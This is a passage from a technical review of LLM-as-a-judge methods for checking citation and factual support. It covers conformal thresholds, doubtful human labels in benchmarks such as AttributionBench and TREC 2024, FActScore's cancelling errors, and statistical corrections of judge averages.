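Nearly all of this gap comes from claims that GPT-5.2 judged to be overstated. It gave "overstated" as the reason for 60% to 66% of its rejections, while the other two models mostly rejected claims for containing details that weren't in the video. On general knowledge, GPT-5.2's rate was 18.7%, Gemini's was 6.0% and Grok's was 6.5%. Without the claims they called overstated, the rates would be about 7.4%, 5.6% and 5.8%. The three models evidently applied different thresholds even though they were given the same written definition.

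Some of the disputed claims are hard for people too. According to one video on a hereditary nail disorder, the nail changes most often affect the thumbs and become less frequent with each finger. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the changes become less severe. Gemini 3 Flash called this overstated, GPT-5.2 called it unverifiable, and Grok called it supported.

GPT-5.2 was also stricter than one of the two human annotators. Of the 102 claims this annotator labelled, it rejected 12 that the annotator accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model's stricter view of overstatement in borderline cases. The other annotator labelled 101 different claims, and GPT-5.2 rejected only five that this annotator accepted.

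These checks provide little evidence about GPT-5.2's extra rejections in the full audit. The researchers chose the claims so that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted about half of them, although it accepted around 95% of claims overall. Each sample therefore contained only about 50 claims that Gemini had accepted, and GPT-5.2 probably rejected only a handful of those. It remains unclear whether GPT-5.2's rejection rate or the lower rates are closer to most people's judgments.

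### A guard with a set catch rate

If a judge ranks claims well but has a badly placed threshold, the obvious remedy is to move the threshold. Goo and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate. Their guard works as follows:

1. Collect citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose what share of unsupported citations to catch, written 1 − α. For a 90% target, α is 0.1.
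3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold, τ.
4. Flag every new citation that scores τ or lower.

With 99 labelled citations and a 90% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so τ is the 90th lowest score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same kind of material as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The guard flags it in 90 of those places, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%.

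The argument holds even with a poor judge, but τ then has to be high enough to catch the unsupported citations that scored well, so the guard also flags many supported ones. Adding one to n matters when there are few labels. With 25 labelled citations, taking the 90th percentile of the scores caught 85% of new unsupported citations, while the guard's rule caught 92%. With about 200, the difference was negligible. The guarantee holds on average over many sets of labelled examples, so the threshold from any one set can be too low.

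Before sending a rejected citation to a person, the guard tries to repair it. It uses word overlap to find the most promising of the other retrieved passages, and moves the citation there if the judge finds that the passage supports the claim. This seldom helped in the models' real answers, because most flagged claims had no support in any of the passages.

Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on 1,375 unsupported pairs from QASA, a collection of questions about research papers. On pairs held back from calibration, the guard's catch rates matched its targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. At the 90% target, it flagged 2.5% to 6.1% of the citations in the models' answers, few enough for a person to check.

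The unsupported pairs from QASA were easy to detect, though. Each paired a claim with another passage from the same paper, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. SciFact's 71 unsupported claims, whose sources are on topic but contradict them, averaged 0.50. When Goo and colleagues applied the 90% threshold from QASA to these claims, the guard caught 37%. The 98% threshold caught 61%. These results don't contradict the guarantee, which assumes that new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones.

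Goo and colleagues could restore the 90% catch rate by calibrating on the SciFact claims, which raised the threshold τ from 0.42 to 0.83. But the guard then flagged about 46% of the citations in the models' answers, and checking nearly half of all citations by hand saves little work. SciFact's contradictions are probably harder to catch than the average bad citation, so the share flagged in practice may be lower. Still, no threshold can separate good citations from bad ones well when the judge's scores for them overlap this much.

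Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating on about 200 flagged citations from the system in question. Taken literally, this cannot raise the threshold, because every flagged citation scored at or below the old one. The judge would still accept the unsupported citations it accepted before. The labelled sample has to include citations that the judge accepted. If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported ones in a random sample means labelling about 4,000, and mistakes in those labels would also shift the threshold.

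## When the human label is itself in doubt

Tests of automated judges count every mismatch with a human label as the judge's error. But sometimes the label is wrong, the annotator had evidence that the judge lacked, or the claim is ambiguous enough to support either verdict. In one test of strong judges, such cases accounted for up to almost half of the measured shortfall. They explain much less of the failure of weaker judges, including the ChatGPT of 2023.

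### Annotators who saw more than the judge

Li and colleagues analysed 321 errors in AttributionBench and traced 26.8% of them to a difference between the information available to the annotators and the information available to GPT-3.5. In 15.6% of the errors, the extract given to GPT-3.5 lacked necessary information or contained an ambiguous reference. In another 11.2%, the label didn't seem to fit the claim and the extract.

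The difference comes from how researchers build these datasets. An annotator opens the cited page, reads as much as necessary and copies the passage that seems useful. The judge later receives only that passage, although the support may be spread across the page. Annotators also usually work through an answer from the beginning, so they know who "he" is by the fourth claim, while the judge may get that claim on its own. A label that is right for the whole page can therefore be wrong for the extract. Li and colleagues warn that their finding doesn't mean a quarter of the labels are wrong.

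Li and colleagues give an example of each problem, but neither fits its category very well. One claim is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The extract, from an article about that season, says that "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough won the competition". GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, but the human label is "not attributable". They explain that "Pickler" is ambiguous without a first name. Another Pickler could in theory have won, but most readers would surely accept the claim. Access to the whole page wouldn't explain the label either, because the full article presumably gives the winner's first name, so the annotator was probably just strict.

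The other claim is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The annotator accepted the claim and GPT-3.5 rejected it. Li and colleagues blame the label because, they argue, the extract alone can't support the claim. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so a reader with the claim in front of them can easily work out which finals the extract means. GPT-3.5 appears to have made an ordinary mistake. It missed the subtraction and wrote that Ireland had been absent since 1994, a year that isn't in the extract.

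Even at face value, the 26.8% leaves most of GPT-3.5's errors standing. With step-by-step reasoning, it got about 923 of the benchmark's 3,296 test claims wrong, or 28%. If 26.8% of those weren't its fault, its error rate would fall to about 20.5%. (This is a rough estimate, because the 321 errors over-represent the smaller datasets.)

Unequal access to the source text is still a problem in newer evaluations. Onweller and colleagues gave their relevance judge only the first part of each long page, so anyone who checks its verdicts by opening the link may read far more than the judge did.

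### What another reader made of the disagreements

Labels can also be wrong because annotators read carelessly. In the TREC 2024 comparison, GPT-4o and the human graders agreed on which of three labels to assign only 56% of the time, although they were given the same sentence and the same passage. The passages were short, typically 500 to 1,000 characters, and the US standards agency NIST had trained the graders.

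Thakur and colleagues also showed graders GPT-4o's label before they chose their own. On 4,165 sentences from 14 other topics, agreement rose to 72%. The label may have alerted graders to something they had overlooked, or they may have deferred to it. The worst disagreements, in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the grader's was no support, were about as common with the label shown (6.3% of cases) as without it (5.9%). This suggests that graders deferred mainly on borderline cases, so the 72% is poor evidence that GPT-4o's labels were right.

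To check whether GPT-4o or the human grader was right, Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled 537 of their disagreements, about 15 per topic, and had another person label them from scratch. The last column below can be calculated from the other two because GPT-4o and the grader chose different labels in every case.

| What the original grader saw | New reader agreed with GPT-4o | New reader agreed with the grader | New reader agreed with neither |
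|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and passage | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Sentence, passage and GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 11% |

Suppose the new reader was right about every disagreement, and GPT-4o and the graders were right whenever they agreed. For graders who hadn't seen GPT-4o's label, this gives:

GPT-4o's accuracy = 56% + 44% × 0.51 = 78%

Graders' accuracy = 56% + 44% × 0.31 = 70%

Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o and a grader can make the same mistake. Still, on these assumptions the human labels are less accurate than the verdicts they are meant to test.

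The new reader is only one person, however, and seems to have had a lower threshold for finding support than the graders. In the disputed cases, the graders chose no support 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose partial support about half the time, and the new reader chose full support half the time. Because GPT-4o usually gave the higher label when it disagreed with a grader, a lenient reader would tend to side with it. Thakur and colleagues take the result as a sign that models can be a reliable alternative to human graders, but agreement on half of the disputed cases is weak evidence for that.

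Some of the graders' labels were plainly wrong. One grader found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19, although the passage gives both ages as 19 and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Graders sometimes overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally found full support where the passage offered none, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they were relying on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as failing to distinguish police from security specialists and overlooking information at the end of a sentence.

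The organisers kept the sentence-by-sentence check for the next edition, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). For the separate task of judging whether a document is relevant, they split each long question into simpler parts to make the assessors' labels more consistent. Splitting sentences in the same way might make graders of support less likely to overlook part of a claim.

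### Eighty claims from research reports

Using expert annotators doesn't remove the doubt. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark for AI research assistants that write long, cited reports on computer science. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts the claims in a report and rates whether the citations fully support them. Experts first chose which claims to check, but they often chose different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language processing therefore assessed 80 preselected claims, using excerpts from the cited sources.

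The researchers and the judge agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim 69% of the time, and on individual citations 75% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements about full support (about 21 of 25), the judge accepted the claim and the researcher did not. The judge probably had a lower threshold than the researchers, who were told to accept a claim only if the sources supported every aspect of it. But the same pattern would appear if nearly all the claims were well supported and the researchers carelessly rejected some of them.

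Many of the disputed claims came from Elicit, one of the research assistants, whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. This is a little strong, because disagreement about full support fell only from 31% to 25%, and with so few claims the change could be due to chance. The team may also have caused some of the confusion by converting all the reports to one format, which they acknowledge may have put Elicit's at a disadvantage in another part of the study.

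It's hard to say whether 69% is low without knowing how often two researchers would agree about the same claim. An earlier part of the study suggests that this depends on who the researchers are. Experts rated the citations in several reports, and the team checked whether the judge favored the same report in each pair. When the questions were close to the experts' fields, the judge and the experts agreed on which report had the larger share of fully supported claims in 63% of pairs. Agreement was only 53% when the experts had written the questions themselves, about topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know a literature well have more specific expectations of how a claim should be supported. With 60 and 75 pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the experts were using outside knowledge, which the usual definition of support rules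 out.

### Ambiguous claims and the ranking of judges

Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels more systematically, in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They ran four chat models on every example and looked for verdicts that contradicted the label. Another model then checked whether the reasoning behind each of these verdicts was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples in which a model had contradicted the label with apparently good reasons. Two members of the team read each one, and sorted them as follows:

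| Finding | Examples | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Wrong label | 117 | 34% |
| Model's error | 68 | 20% |

The label was clearly right in only a fifth of these cases. The task was difficult even for the researchers, who agreed on 52% of the examples before a second round of review.

These proportions don't apply to labels in general, because Seo and colleagues selected examples where the model's answer was likely to be defensible. They also caution against treating the 16% of the whole collection that they removed or corrected as a general rate. They had discarded many vague statements beforehand, which would make the original benchmarks look cleaner than they are. They didn't inspect examples where all four models agreed with the label, so they would have missed any mistake that the models and the annotators shared.

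Contextual ambiguity was the most common kind, at 38%. In one example, the source discusses a photographer called Richardson and the claim names Terry Richardson, the same problem as in the Pickler example. Linguistic ambiguity made up another 30%. In one case, a bookmaker said that an offensive tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and readers can disagree about whether that is an apology. The rest mostly depended on background knowledge, such as that H₂O is water, or on how much rounding to allow.

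For claims like these, the verdict depends on the rule the judge follows. Seo and colleagues' basic prompt lets a judge accept a claim that the source strongly implies but doesn't state. Onweller and colleagues require their judge to fail a claim if its support is uncertain. The same ambiguous citation could easily pass one test and fail the other, even if neither judge misreads anything.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised every judge's score, but by different amounts. The last column below shows how much of the gap between each judge's original score and a perfect score these changes closed.

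| Judge | Macro-F1, original labels | Macro-F1, after clean-up | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 42% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 29% |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 66.9 | 78.1 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59.0 | 67.2 | 20% |

This is how MiniCheck lost its lead over o1. The stronger chat models generally gained more, which makes sense because when a judge makes few mistakes, bad labels cause a larger share of its mismatches.

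However, the method of selection exaggerates the effect for chat models. On the ambiguous examples alone, o1's macro-F1 was 9.4, far worse than guessing. These examples were in the set because chat models had contradicted their labels, so another chat model was bound to do badly on them. This is a likelier explanation than Seo and colleagues' suggestion that the benchmarks label ambiguous claims differently, because inconsistent labels would push a score towards the level of guessing, not far below it. MiniCheck, a different kind of model, scored 30.9. Removing the examples therefore helped o1 more than MiniCheck, and some of the change in ranking is probably an artefact of the selection.

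Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85% of the cleaned examples but on only 69% of the ambiguous ones. Because this comparison doesn't use the labels, it is firmer evidence that those claims really are ambiguous.

The clean-up also affects how lenient judges appear. The collection began with almost equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims and ended with 897 supported and 693 unsupported, so most of the corrections must have changed "not supported" to "supported". Some of the apparent leniency of judges is due to annotators being too strict or reading carelessly.

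### How much the labels can explain

A simple calculation shows how far wrong labels can lower a score. Suppose that a share e of the labels in a two-label test are wrong, and that the judge is right with probability a, whether or not the label is. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Solving for the judge's real accuracy gives:

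a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

GPT-3.5's measured accuracy on AttributionBench was 72%. If 10% of the labels were wrong, its real accuracy would be (0.72 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 77.5%. For GPT-3.5 to have been right every time, 28% of the labels would have to be wrong. In practice, judges and annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult claims. When they make the same mistake, the judge's wrong verdict is counted as correct, so its real accuracy may be lower than the formula gives.

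Wrong labels can explain even less of ChatGPT's low accuracy on New Bing's citations, which was 55%. GPT-4 matched 85% of the same labels, so unless it shared many of the annotators' mistakes, no more than about 15% of the labels can be wrong. Even if ChatGPT had been right in all of those cases, its accuracy would have been only 70%. At least two thirds of its measured errors were therefore real, and some, such as accepting Andrew Ng as an author, are beyond dispute.

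Newer models also make errors that no careful reader would defend. Seo and colleagues' 68 confirmed model errors include a test of GPT-4o on data from a small malaria vaccine trial. The claim was that infection rates in the placebo and vaccine groups differed by 0.643. All six people in the placebo group became infected, as did five of the 14 in the vaccine group, so the claim is correct:

6/6 − 5/14 = 0.643

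GPT-4o counted 13 people in the vaccine group instead of 14, got 0.615 and rejected the claim. o3-mini accepted a claim that a city council had approved a plan unanimously, though the transcript recorded only that the motion had carried. In nearly half of the 68 errors, the model overlooked a detail in the claim, such as that a man was his father's youngest son. In over a third, it misread the source.

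Even on the cleaned labels, the best result was a macro-F1 of 88.7, from o1 with worked examples. Some bad labels probably remain, but judges also make mistakes in tests where researchers planted the errors and know what they changed. The eight judges compared in July 2026 accepted about one in seven of the claims with the subtlest alterations.

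## How wrong verdicts can add up to a nearly right average

A judge that gets many individual claims wrong can still produce an average close to the human one, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. For example, ChatGPT was one of the judges used in 2023 for FActScore, a method for scoring the factual precision of long texts, and its averages were much closer to the human averages than its record on single citations would suggest.

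### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. The systems were ChatGPT, its relative InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) and the search engine PerplexityAI. The automatic version of FActScore then works as follows:

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 of them on average.
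2. For each fact, a retrieval program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
3. The judge receives the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. The biography's score is the share of its facts that the judge calls true, and the system's score is the average over its biographies.

In symbols, for a biography y by a system M and a reference corpus C:

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

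FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over all the biographies M wrote

The average leaves out people the system declined to write about. Every fact in a biography has equal weight, and facts unrelated to the person count as unsupported.

FActScore checks facts against a corpus the researchers chose, in this case Wikipedia, and ignores any citations in the text. A sentence can therefore lose points even if its own citation fully supports it. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support for three. PerplexityAI cites pages, but its unsupported sentences had citations about as often (37.6%) as its supported ones (36.0%). Still, FActScore's judge has much the same task as a judge of citations, which is to decide whether a text supports a claim.

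To test the judges, Min and colleagues paid people to split and check the same biographies, at about $4 each. The human scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

### When errors cancel

Suppose a share s of a system's facts is truly supported, and the judge has a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate a. It accepts the supported facts that it doesn't wrongly reject, plus the unsupported facts that it wrongly accepts:

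reported score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Subtracting the true share s leaves the aggregate error:

aggregate error = (1 − s)a − sr

The first term is the share of all facts that were falsely accepted, and the second is the share that were falsely rejected. The aggregate error is zero whenever the two shares are equal, however large they are.

A hypothetical judge accepts 30% of unsupported facts and rejects 20% of supported ones. It checks 1,000 facts, of which 600 are supported. It wrongly accepts 120 of the 400 unsupported facts and wrongly rejects 120 of the 600 supported ones. These errors cancel out, so it reports the correct score of 60%, although 240 of its verdicts are wrong.

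This only works because the text happens to have the right mix of facts. The same judge does worse on texts with more or fewer supported facts:

| Truly supported, per 1,000 | False acceptances | False rejections | Reported as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 180 | 80 | 500 |
| 600 | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| 800 | 60 | 160 | 700 |

The judge overrates the worst text by ten points and underrates the best by ten. It still puts the three in the right order, and rearranging the formula explains why:

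reported score = a + (1 − a − r)s

Suppose the judge accepts a share a of unsupported facts and rejects a share r of supported ones. If a and r are the same for every system and add up to less than one, a system with a larger share s of supported facts always gets a higher score. The score gaps between systems are the true gaps multiplied by 1 − a − r, which is 0.5 here. The errors cancel exactly only when s equals a/(a + r).

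### ChatGPT as the judge

These are the results for ChatGPT with retrieved passages. The F1 is for finding unsupported facts, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Biographies by | Human score | ChatGPT's score | Aggregate error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 47.6 | 5.1 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 65.1 | 6.8 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 72.3 | 0.8 | 65.8 |

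ChatGPT overestimated all three systems but ranked them correctly. Min and colleagues don't give the number of false acceptances and false rejections, but for ChatGPT's own biographies the published figures are enough to reconstruct them. Of every 1,000 facts, 417 were unsupported and the judge rejected 349. If x is the number of unsupported facts it correctly rejected, then:

F1 = 2x / (417 + 349) = 0.802, so x ≈ 307

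That leaves about 110 false acceptances and 42 false rejections. The judge got about 152 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, but the two kinds of error partly cancelled, so the net error was 68 facts, or 6.8 points. This reconstruction is approximate, partly because the F1 pools all the facts, while FActScore scores each biography first and then averages the scores.

An aggregate error of 6.8 points is less impressive than it sounds. A judge that tossed a coin for each fact would report about 50% for any text, and would be off by only 8.3 points on ChatGPT's biographies. But it would give all three systems about the same score, so ChatGPT's correct ranking of them is better evidence that its verdicts were of some use. That evidence isn't very strong, because a random ordering of three systems would be right one time in six.

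It may seem strange that ChatGPT had its lowest F1 on PerplexityAI's texts, where its average was most accurate. The F1 scores in different rows aren't comparable, though, because unsupported facts are rarer in PerplexityAI's texts. A judge that rejects everything gets an F1 of 58.3 on ChatGPT's texts and only 30.9 on PerplexityAI's. The second figure implies that about 18% of the facts were unsupported. With that share and the error rates from the reconstruction, the F1 would fall from 80 to about 72 even though the judge was no worse. More than half of the drop to 65.8 may therefore come from the mix of facts. (The human score implies that 28.5% of PerplexityAI's facts were unsupported. The published figures don't explain the difference, so a reconstruction like the one above wouldn't be safe for these texts.)

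### A weaker judge with a better average

Min and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Given the same kind of passages, it overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17.1 points. They then combined it with a second method, which hides each word of a fact in turn and estimates from the reference text how likely the hidden word is. If the average likelihood is above a set threshold, the method accepts the fact. The combination accepts a fact only if both methods do.

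In one example, LLaMA accepted the statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect, and the second method correctly rejected the statement.

The same reconstruction works for the other judges of ChatGPT's biographies. The numbers are per 1,000 facts.

| Judge | False acceptances | False rejections | Wrong verdicts | Net error |
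|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no passages | 351 | 33 | 384 | +318 |
| ChatGPT | 110 | 42 | 152 | +68 |
| ChatGPT with second method | 74 | 121 | 195 | −47 |
| LLaMA | 212 | 41 | 253 | +171 |
| LLaMA with second method | 124 | 120 | 244 | +4 |

Adding the second method to LLaMA removed 88 false acceptances but added 79 false rejections, so the number of wrong verdicts hardly changed. The average, however, went from 17 points too high to almost exactly right. LLaMA with the second method has nearly the same error rates as the invented judge above, and the mix of facts in ChatGPT's biographies happens to be close to the one at which those errors cancel.

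ChatGPT alone was the best judge of individual facts in the table, with far fewer wrong verdicts than the LLaMA combination. But most of its errors were false acceptances, so they didn't fully cancel out in the average. Combining ChatGPT with the second method produced more wrong verdicts but a slightly smaller aggregate error. Choosing a judge by aggregate error alone could easily lead to one that is worse at checking individual facts.

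Min and colleagues write that their estimator has an error rate of less than 2%. This is the error in a system's average score, and about a quarter of the verdicts behind one of those averages were wrong. The figure also uses the best method for each system. The LLaMA combination was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but it underestimated PerplexityAI by 9.9 points. PerplexityAI's texts have more supported facts to reject by mistake and fewer unsupported ones to accept. LLaMA without the second method was off by only 0.1 points for PerplexityAI. Someone scoring a new system needs some human labels to know which method will be closest. Min and colleagues recommend running both ChatGPT and the LLaMA combination and reporting how well their scores correlate, which is a sensible check but can't reveal an error that both methods share.

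### What happened without the source

ChatGPT did much worse when it judged facts from memory, without any passages. It overestimated InstructGPT's score by 39.6 points and ChatGPT's by 31.7. According to the reconstruction, it accepted about 84% of the unsupported facts in ChatGPT's biographies. A model that checks its own writing or a related model's from memory will presumably often make the same factual errors.

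Without passages, ChatGPT's score for PerplexityAI's texts was off by only 3.3 points, even though its F1 for unsupported facts there was 25.4, lower than that of a judge that rejects everything. It also gave PerplexityAI the lowest score of the three systems, when people had given it the highest. A researcher who tested ChatGPT on those texts alone might have concluded from the small error that it didn't need a source.

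### Thirty errors and where they came from

Min and colleagues looked at 30 facts that ChatGPT had judged wrongly with retrieved passages:

| Apparent cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| No direct evidence in the retrieved passages | 70% |
| Distracted by other passages | 17% |
| Fact depends on its context | 7% |
| Wrong despite having the right passage | 3% |
| Mistake by the annotators | 3% |

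This seems to contradict the AttrScore analysis, which traced most of ChatGPT's errors to overlooking the context in the source. Here, ChatGPT almost never failed when given only the right passage.

Part of the explanation is that the two tests gave ChatGPT different material. In AttrScore's New Bing test, it received the evidence for one citation, while in FActScore it received the five passages the retrieval program found. If the program misses the passage that supports a fact, a careful judge will reject the fact and be marked wrong. FActScore's atomic facts are also simpler to check than New Bing's full sentences.

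However, a lack of evidence doesn't excuse a false acceptance. If a biography credits an actor with a film they weren't in, Wikipedia will seldom contain a direct denial. The judge has to notice that none of the passages mentions the film and reject the claim. Accepting it is the same mistake ChatGPT made with New Bing's extrapolatory answers.

Many of the 70% must be mistakes of this kind. In the reconstruction, false acceptances make up about 72% of ChatGPT's errors. If the sample has the same mix, about 22 of its 30 errors are false acceptances. The passages lacked direct evidence in 21 of the 30 cases, so at least 13 of those 21 would be false acceptances. Better retrieval would prevent some of them by finding a passage that contradicts the claim, but a stricter judge would have rejected the claims anyway. Min and colleagues ask "True or False?" without telling the judge to rely only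 on the passages, which may have made these mistakes more common.

### Scores that differ and rankings that agree

Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, repeated the test with four open models as judges, using the human-made facts from the original study. They report these scores, in percent:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
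| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |

All four judges rank the systems correctly, even Olmo, which overestimates InstructGPT by almost 25 points. They also all make the systems look more alike than they are, as the formula predicts for a judge with constant error rates. Qwen is the best warning against testing a judge on a single system. It was off by 0.3 points on InstructGPT's texts and by 18.9 on PerplexityAI's. (The paper's prose sometimes gets the direction of these errors backwards. It describes Llama 3.1 as slightly overestimating PerplexityAI's score, for instance, although 62.5 is nine points below the human figure.)

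Lage and Ostermann then scored ten models with a fully open version, in which Olmo splits the biographies into facts and Gemma judges them. Its scores have a correlation of over 0.99 with those of the original ChatGPT version, but they are 8 to 25 points lower. ChatGPT's own score fell from 71.6 to 46.5. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't change if one judge is much stricter throughout. Gemma had slightly overestimated ChatGPT's score when people split the text into facts, so the drop may come mainly from how Olmo splits it.

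The ranking doesn't stay quite the same, though Lage and Ostermann say it does. The original LLaMA version puts ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4, while the open version puts GPT-4 ahead by 3.6 points. Most of these models also have no human score, so the high correlation shows that the automatic judges agree with each other, not that they are right.

Rankings of systems by how well their citations support their sentences are similarly robust to wrong verdicts. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human graders in the TREC 2024 comparison, yet Thakur and colleagues found that its ranking of the 45 systems correlated with the human ranking at a Kendall's τ above 0.79. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.79 means the rankings agree on about nine pairs in ten.

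GPT-4o's averages were less accurate. The competition counts partial support as half a point, and on that scale GPT-4o's verdicts average 64% across all the labelled sentences, compared with 53% for the graders. Upadhyay and colleagues report a similar result for the 2025 competition, where GPT-OSS-120B ranked systems well but its scores on individual queries varied more. The same model rejected almost half of the valid citations in Leung and colleagues' test.

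### Which uses can tolerate the errors

Averaging removes only some of a judge's error. Chance alone would make the score of a single 35-fact biography vary by about 13 points in either direction, given ChatGPT's reconstructed error rates. For all of ChatGPT's biographies together, some 5,400 facts, the variation shrinks to about one point. The real variation is probably larger, since errors within a biography tend to have the same cause. Checking more facts doesn't reduce the judge's average overestimate of 6.8 points.

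A judge like this can therefore rank systems that are far apart if it makes similar errors on all of them. It can also track one system over time if the type of text doesn't change much. An estimate of how often a system is right needs more care, because the error can be large and in either direction. For example, unsupported rates varied several-fold between judges of the same scientific answers.

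ChatGPT isn't accurate enough to decide whether a particular claim has support. In the reconstruction, it accepted 651 of every 1,000 facts, and 110 of those 651 were unsupported. A reader who trusted every accepted fact would be wrong about one time in six, and averaging would not correct those errors.

Comparing systems is risky if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose sources support 70% of system A's claims and 65% of system B's, but B copies more wording from its sources. The judge might accept 20% of A's unsupported claims and 40% of B's, and reject 20% of A's supported claims but only 10% of B's. It would then report 62% for A and 72.5% for B, wrongly ranking B higher.

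FActScore's results show that error rates vary between systems. If ChatGPT had judged all three systems with the same error rates, every gap between their scores would have shrunk. Instead, the gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT grew from 15.8 points to 17.5.

### Correcting the average with a labelled sample

A researcher can estimate a judge's aggregate error by having people label a random sample of the claims, and then subtract it:

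corrected score = judge's score on all claims − judge's average error on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge accepts 65% of 10,000 claims. People label a random sample of 200 and accept 117, while the judge accepts 130 of the same 200. The judge accepts 13 too many, or 6.5% of the sample, so subtracting 6.5 points from 65% gives a corrected score of 58.5%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this correction, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, is right on average however bad the judge is. A tuned version weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are, so if the judge is useless, only the human labels count.

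Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction from medical testing. It uses the labelled sample to estimate the judge's two error rates, and then solves the earlier formula for s:

s = (reported score − a) / (1 − a − r)

If the invented judge reports 70%, the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.50, or 80%, which matches the last row of its table.

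The methods need different numbers of labels. The table below uses Chen and colleagues' formulas with the error rates reconstructed for ChatGPT on biographies it wrote. It assumes that the judge can check an unlimited number of facts and that the facts are independent.

| Method | Labels for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, no judge | about 370 |
| Solving for s with estimated error rates | about 420 |
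| Subtracting the average error | about 230 |
| Subtracting the error, tuned | about 200 |

With the error-rate method, the researcher would need more labels to reach the same precision with ChatGPT's verdicts than without them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and their formula implies that a judge with equal error rates has to be right at least 85% of the time before its verdicts save any labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, met the condition for their method, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

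The error-rate method works better when the labelled sample comes from different material than the claims being scored. Suppose a researcher labels claims from a system with 60% support, where the invented judge's errors cancel, and then uses the judge on a system with 80% support. The judge's score for the second system is 70%, and subtracting the average error leaves it there because that error was zero in the labelled sample. Solving for s gives the correct 80%.

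This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can fail if they aren't. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The task is different from checking citations, but the arithmetic is the same. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points better. These are the estimates of its lead, in points, with 95% intervals:

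| Method | Estimated lead | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates shared between the models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error rates estimated for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Average error subtracted for each model, tuned | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

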